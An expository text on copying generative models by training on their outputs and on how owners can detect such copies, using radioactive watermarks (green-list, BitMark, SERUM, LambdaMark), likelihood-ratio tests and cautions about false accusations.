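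An explicit copy provides a more general test. Janus-4o can compute the probability of any image's tokens, including those of new GPT-4o images outside its training data. As in maximum likelihood training, the average negative log-probability of these new images equals the forward KL divergence plus a constant, the entropy of the original's images in the copy's tokens. If one version of the copy averages 5,000 nats per image and another 4,900, the second is closer to the original in forward KL by 100 nats. Images with unusually low probabilities would also show what kinds of picture the copy has missed.

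This test doesn't measure how close the better copy is to the original. The service doesn't return probabilities, so the original's entropy is unknown, and 4,900 nats could be nearly perfect or far off. The figures are also comparable only between copies that use the same codec.

A tester could also measure how accurately a discriminator tells the two models' outputs apart, as Ma and colleagues did for text. This works whatever codecs the copies use. But a discriminator can rely on traces of file compression or a decoder's texture, so high accuracy does not necessarily mean that the two models generate images of different subjects.

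### Kokoro-82M

Speech models can learn from closed services in the same way. Kokoro-82M is a small text-to-speech model with 82 million parameters and open weights. Its developer says the training data included synthetic speech from large providers' closed models, along with public-domain and permissively licensed recordings (hexgrad, 2025, *Kokoro-82M*).

| Version | Training audio | Languages and voices | Training time on A100 processors | Training cost |
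|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19, December 2024 | under 100 hours | 1 language, 10 voices | 500 hours | $400 |
| 1.0, January 2025 | a few hundred hours | 8 languages, 54 voices | 500 hours | $600 |

The audio may not have cost much to collect either. By hexgrad's estimate, 1,000 characters of text make about a minute of speech, so 300 hours would take about 18 million characters. That would cost $270 at $15 per million characters, or $1,800 at $100 per million. The actual cost is unknown, and volunteers contributed some of the synthetic audio.

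Kokoro shows that a useful speech model can be trained cheaply with audio from closed services, but it is not a controlled copying experiment. hexgrad does not name the services or say how much of the audio they supplied. The data probably mix output from several models with human speech, so there is no single distribution to compare Kokoro with. The claim that its quality is comparable to that of larger models is about how it sounds.

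Kokoro's design also limits what it could copy. It uses the architecture of StyleTTS 2, in which a diffusion model can draw a different speaking style for each sentence. Kokoro leaves out the diffusion model and relies on stored voices, so it should deliver a given sentence in nearly the same way every time. If a closed service read the sentence with several intonations, Kokoro would lose most of that variety, and listeners who heard only one recording of each sentence could not detect the loss.

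A controlled study would use a speech generator that the researchers could sample freely. They would train copies on, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 hours of its output, then have the original and each copy read the same new sentences many times. Comparing the spread of pitch, pauses and speed would show whether each copy had learned the range of deliveries or only a typical one. Parallel WaveNet used the original's probabilities to train its copy, but its listening tests did not show which of these the copy had learned.

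### Disputed permission

hexgrad describes all of Kokoro's training audio as "permissive/non-copyrighted", including the synthetic speech from closed services, and links to guidance from the US Copyright Office. Under that guidance, material that a machine generates without human authorship does not qualify for copyright. Other countries may treat such material differently.

A provider's terms of service can forbid customers to train other models on its outputs, and those terms would still apply if no one owned the copyright in the outputs. hexgrad excluded synthetic speech generated by custom voice clones, which avoids some disputes over imitating a particular person, but describing the data as "permissive" does not establish that the closed services gave permission.

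Public datasets of outputs further complicate enforcing a service's terms. The person who queried the service accepted those terms, but someone who later downloads 91,000 of its images may not have, and can train a copy without querying the service at all. Even if the owner could act against the first person, it is less clear what it could require of the second.

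## Detecting a copy through watermarks and likelihood tests

A model's owner who suspects a company of training on the model's outputs usually can't inspect the company's training data, but can query the suspect model and examine its outputs. If the owner hid a watermark in the original model's outputs, it can look for the same pattern in the suspect's. If the original model can compute probabilities, the owner can also check how probable the suspect's outputs are under it.

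A watermark is a hidden pattern that the owner can detect, usually with a secret key. *TextSeal* (2026) calls a watermark radioactive if a model trained on watermarked outputs inherits a detectable bias. Unlike Hu and Pang's random noise, which was meant to make copies worse, a radioactive watermark leaves the copy useful but traceable. In *TextSeal*'s experiments, student models trained on watermarked text improved on a mathematics test about as much as those trained on unmarked text, and all three watermarks tested remained detectable in the students.

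### Shifting token probabilities

Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced a widely used watermark for language models in 2023. For each token, the system does the following:

1. It combines a secret key with the preceding tokens to start a random number generator.
2. It uses the random numbers to put a share γ of the vocabulary on a green list and the rest on a red list.
3. It adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token, which multiplies that token's probability by e^δ before rescaling.
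4. It draws the next token from the adjusted probabilities.

Suppose the model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, only B is green, and δ = 1. The probability of B rises to 0.54, while A falls to 0.33 and C to 0.13. If the model gave a red token a probability of 0.99, the same δ would lower it only to 0.97. The watermark therefore mostly affects places where several tokens have a substantial probability.

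To test a text, the owner recreates the lists from the key and counts the green tokens. Unmarked text should contain about γT of them in T tokens, so the owner computes

z = (green tokens − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

With γ = 1/2, an unmarked 200-token text should have about 100 green tokens. If a text has 130, z is 4.2, a score that about one in 90,000 unmarked texts would reach by chance.

A copy usually shows a weaker bias. If 52% of its tokens are green, a 200-token reply gives a z-score of only 0.6, but 10,000 tokens from many replies give a z-score of 4. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) showed that such weak traces can reliably reveal whether a language model trained on a watermarked model's text.

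The copy learns the bias because maximum likelihood training fits the deployed system's distribution, including its preference for green tokens. The bias should be easiest to learn when the green lists depend on only one or two preceding tokens, since each context then appears often in the copy's training data. But an outsider could then also work out part of the lists by tabulating which tokens follow which.

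### BitMark

Detecting a token watermark in an image is harder because the owner has to turn the finished picture back into tokens. Kerner, Meintz and colleagues (2025), in *BitMark for Infinity*, found that only 2.4% of tokens stayed the same when they decoded and re-encoded pictures from Infinity, an autoregressive image model. But Infinity writes each token as 32 bits, and 77% of the bits stayed the same, so BitMark watermarks the bits.

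The watermark's green list contains the bit pairs 01 and 10. After a 0, the system adds δ to the logit for 1, and after a 1, it adds δ to the logit for 0. With δ = 2, a bit that had a 50% chance of being chosen now has an 88% chance. In one test, 57.6% of the pairs in re-encoded watermarked images were green, compared with about 50% in ordinary images. Because each image has more than 300,000 pairs, this excess gives a z-score of about 88. At this strength, the watermark had little effect on image quality, and generation took about 10% longer.

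To test whether the watermark was radioactive, meaning that it carries over to models trained on watermarked images, Kerner and colleagues generated watermarked images with Infinity, fine-tuned other models on them for five passes, and ran the detector on the fine-tuned models' images. They set the detector to flag 1% of unmarked images.

| Student | Family | Student's images detected |
|---|---|---|
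| Infinity-2B | autoregressive | 99.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | diffusion | 98.9% |
| VAR, four sizes | autoregressive | 24% to 26% |
| RAR, four sizes | autoregressive | 3% to 4% |

The student's model family does not predict these results, since the diffusion model kept the watermark far better than two of the autoregressive models, VAR and RAR. Kerner and colleagues suggest that these two did worse because they generate images from category labels instead of text prompts.

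Even a low detection rate can identify a copy if the owner collects enough images. At a 4% detection rate, the detector would flag about 40 of 1,000 images, compared with about 10 for a model that isn't a copy. That difference is more than nine standard deviations, provided the false-positive rate is in fact 1% for models of the same design that aren't copies.

### Why diffusion students lose many watermarks

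BitMark's result with Stable Diffusion was unexpected, because earlier watermarks had not carried over to diffusion models. *Are Watermarks for Diffusion Models Radioactive?* (Dubiński, Meintz and colleagues, 2025) concluded that existing techniques could not ensure that a watermark passes from one diffusion model to the next. *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models* (Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) traces the loss to the student's training. The encoder that compresses images into codes can erase the watermark, and noising and denoising those codes can remove what is left.

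They blame the codes because watermarks did carry over to diffusion models that train directly on pixels. Those models typically work with images as small as 32 by 32 pixels, so few copyists would choose one. If Ditria and Drummond's model worked on pixels, that may explain why their 2023 paper, *Hey That's Mine! Imperceptible Watermarks are Preserved in Diffusion Generated Outputs*, reported the opposite result two years earlier.

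A watermark is more likely to survive if it changes something the encoder keeps. *HMARK* (2025) argues for semantic watermarks, which slightly alter features a person could recognize, because diffusion models learn such features. Kerner and colleagues credit BitMark's success to small changes throughout the image, in both its coarse structure and its details.

Kociszewski, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2026), in *SERUM*, instead change the noise from which a diffusion model starts:

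starting noise = √(1 − α) × fresh noise + √α × fixed pattern

The owner uses the same pattern for every image and trains a small network to recognize its effect on the finished images. Kociszewski and colleagues report that they could still detect the watermark in images from models fine-tuned on watermarked images. The 2025 finding therefore applies to the watermarks available at the time, and a diffusion student can inherit a suitable watermark.

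### Speech and music

*LambdaMark* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also places its audio watermark in features that a student is likely to learn. An encoder turns a recording into a sequence of numerical summaries of its content and sound. LambdaMark adds the same small shift to every summary, in a direction that depends on a 32-bit message, and a second network turns the result back into sound. To read the message, the owner encodes a clip and averages its summaries.

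Li and colleagues watermarked 2,500 recordings of people reading aloud, fine-tuned three audio generators on them, and tested 100 new clips from each. The owner of a speech generator could mark its outputs the same way.

| Student | Weights trained | Clips detected | Message bits recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticVocoder | all | 100% | 96.5% |
| YourTTS | all | 99% | 86.6% |
| AudioLDM2, a diffusion model | whole denoising network | 89% | 82.4% |
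| AudioLDM2 | a small added set | 69% | 73.7% |

Guessing would recover 50% of the bits. The detector raised no false alarms on clips from models that had not trained on watermarked recordings. SemanticVocoder's result is the least surprising, because LambdaMark uses the same model to turn its shifted summaries into sound. Li and colleagues think AudioLDM2 retained less of the watermark because repeated denoising can reshape the details that carry it. AudioLDM2 also needed more examples. When the training data included only 100 watermarked recordings, the detector caught 59% of AudioLDM2's clips, compared with 99% of YourTTS's.

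Speech models that use discrete tokens weaken the watermark signal too. Li and colleagues recovered 74.4% of the bits from one such model, Spark-TTS, but only after strengthening the watermark, which can harm the sound. They explain that rounding audio to a fixed set of tokens discards some of the fine patterns that encode the message.

An earlier test with a music generator had the same problem. In *Watermarking Training Data of Music Generation Models*, Epple, Shilov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned MusicGen, an autoregressive model of codec tokens, on music clips, half of which had a watermark. They measured how often a detector gave a higher value to a clip from this model than to one from a model trained on unmarked music, so 50% is chance.

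| Watermark | Result |
|---|---|
| AudioSeal, an inaudible neural watermark | 49% |
| AudioSeal applied 50 times | 71% |
| steady tone at 10 Hz, too low to hear | 71% |
| steady tone at 440 Hz | 78% |

MusicGen's codec removed most of AudioSeal's signal before training. Applying AudioSeal 50 times helped but badly distorted the music. A simple filter would remove the 10 Hz tone. Epple and colleagues also started each clip with watermarked music, so they measured how well the models continued a watermark they had just been given. Clips generated from a text prompt alone might show less of the watermark.

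In *Hidden Echoes Survive Training in Audio To Audio Generative Instrument Models*, Tralie, Amery and colleagues (2024) added a faint echo, delayed by one or two milliseconds, to every training clip. All three kinds of model they trained reproduced the echo. It was strongest in DDSP, which controls a simple synthesizer, weaker in RAVE, which combines an autoencoder with adversarial training, and weakest in a diffusion model. The diffusion model sometimes confused echoes whose delays differed by a single audio sample, so an owner who gave each customer a different echo would have to space the delays further apart.

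### Testing the suspect's outputs with the original's evaluator

An owner who never added a watermark may still be able to compare likelihoods. The owner collects outputs y₁, …, y_m from the suspected copy and computes their probabilities under its own model, p. Because the owner runs p itself, it can do this even if the model's public interface returns no probabilities.

A high probability proves little by itself. Short, common sentences are probable under any language model, and the recordings that van den Oord and colleagues found to be most probable under a speech model were almost silent. The owner therefore needs a reference model r, which should be a good model of the same kind of output that has never trained on the original's outputs. It then averages the log-ratio

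(1/m) Σ log [p(yᵢ)/r(yᵢ)]

Over many of the suspect's outputs, the average of log p(x)/r(x) approaches KL(q‖r) − KL(q‖p), where q, p and r are the distributions of the suspect, the original and the reference. A positive value means the suspect is closer to the original than to the reference in reverse KL.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The original gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the reference gives 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. If the suspect produces them 68, 21 and 11 times in 100 attempts, the log-ratios add up to about 31 nats, so these answers are about 28 trillion times as probable under the original as under the reference.

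That enormous ratio shows that the two models resemble each other, but not why. If both companies trained on the same collection of text, in which 70% of writers give the first answer, a model trained without copying would produce nearly the same counts. Building both models from the same starting model has a similar effect. So does imitating the original's style, since a developer can hire writers to produce similarly short, cheerful answers without collecting any of the original's outputs.

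The owner can reduce this problem by comparing the suspect with several innocent models trained on similar data. If the suspect's average exceeds those of 19 comparable innocent models, the chance of this happening without copying is about one in 20. Showing that the chance is much smaller would require many more innocent models, which may not exist. If the owner used a watermark with a randomly chosen key, the owner can calculate the chance of a coincidental match without finding other models.

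The most useful prompts for detecting a copy have arbitrary answers, such as a request to invent a village and name its mayor. Two models trained on the same text are unlikely to favor the same unusual names, but a copy would learn them from the original's replies. Shared errors can help too, because copies tend to reproduce the original's mistakes. However, a model can also pick up these names and errors from the original's replies that users have posted online.

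The test is easiest for language models that answer without hidden reasoning. The owner of an autoregressive image model has to re-encode the suspect's pictures. This changes many of the tokens, so the owner should process the innocent models' pictures in the same way. For a diffusion model, each likelihood takes hundreds of network evaluations.

A GAN owner has no practical way to test for copying with likelihoods, because almost all images from even a close copy would have zero density under the original. Adding noise avoids the zeros, but estimating the density is then very slow. The owner can instead compare sets of images using FID or a trained classifier, but these tests would also be misled if both models were trained on the same photographs. A GAN owner who expects copying therefore has more reason to watermark the model's images in advance.

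### Removal and mixed training data

A copyist can try to remove a watermark before training. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) describes how a user might paraphrase watermarked text to reduce the number of green tokens. A copyist could do the same with a second language model, but the copy would then learn some of the paraphraser's style and mistakes.

For images, the equivalent is to pass each picture through another model's encoder and decoder. BitMark's detector still found every watermarked image after re-encoding by Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, and 91.6% after a stronger attack that regenerates the picture from noise. Rotating images by a random angle of up to 180 degrees reduced detection to 20%, although an owner could straighten them before running the detector.

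In another attack, a program repeatedly repainted parts of each image. The detector still caught 89% of the results, and each image took more than 12 minutes, so processing a dataset of 91,000 images would take one processor over two years. But Kerner and colleagues tested only the altered images, not students trained on them, and a student's watermark could be much weaker.

Mixing in unmarked data also weakens the signal. As a rough guide, suppose a copy trained entirely on watermarked text produces 54% green tokens, and a copy trained on text that is only a tenth watermarked produces 50.4%. Reaching a z of 4 takes 2,500 tokens from the first copy and 250,000 from the second. In Epple and colleagues' experiment with the 440 Hz tone, reducing the watermarked share from 50% to 10% lowered the detector's result from 78% to 68%. *ModelShield* (Pang, Qi and colleagues, 2024) responds to dilution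 by testing only those of the suspect's outputs that have the strongest watermark signal.

### False accusations

The counting test can exaggerate the evidence because its formula assumes that each token or bit is an independent draw. In unmarked images from Infinity, Kerner and colleagues found that z had a standard deviation of 1.64, rather than the 1 that the formula implies. Under the formula, a z of 4 or more would occur by chance in about one in 30,000 images, but with this wider spread it would occur in about one in 90.

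An owner can check for a false positive by repeating the count with thousands of random keys it has never used. If many of them give values as high as the real key's, the result is not evidence of copying. BitMark's short bit patterns allow few alternative lists, so an owner using it would have to test unmarked images instead.

Another error can arise when the owner feeds its watermarked text to the suspect and counts how often the suspect's predicted next token is green. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) warns that this test can wrongly flag an innocent model with a similar language distribution. For example, suppose the owner's system writes several drafts and keeps the one with the most green tokens. It will tend to keep drafts in which the most natural next word happened to be green, and any good language model will predict those words.

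Pang and colleagues treat a suspect as a copy if the chance of a coincidence is below 5%. An owner who tested 20 innocent models at that threshold would wrongly accuse one on average, even if the test worked as intended.

In *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025), the test starts by assuming that the suspect did not train on the watermarked data, and a strong enough signal is a reason to reject that assumption. A positive result doesn't show who collected the data or whether they had permission. A developer who trained on a public dataset of watermarked images would test positive, and so would one who trained on images collected by querying the service.
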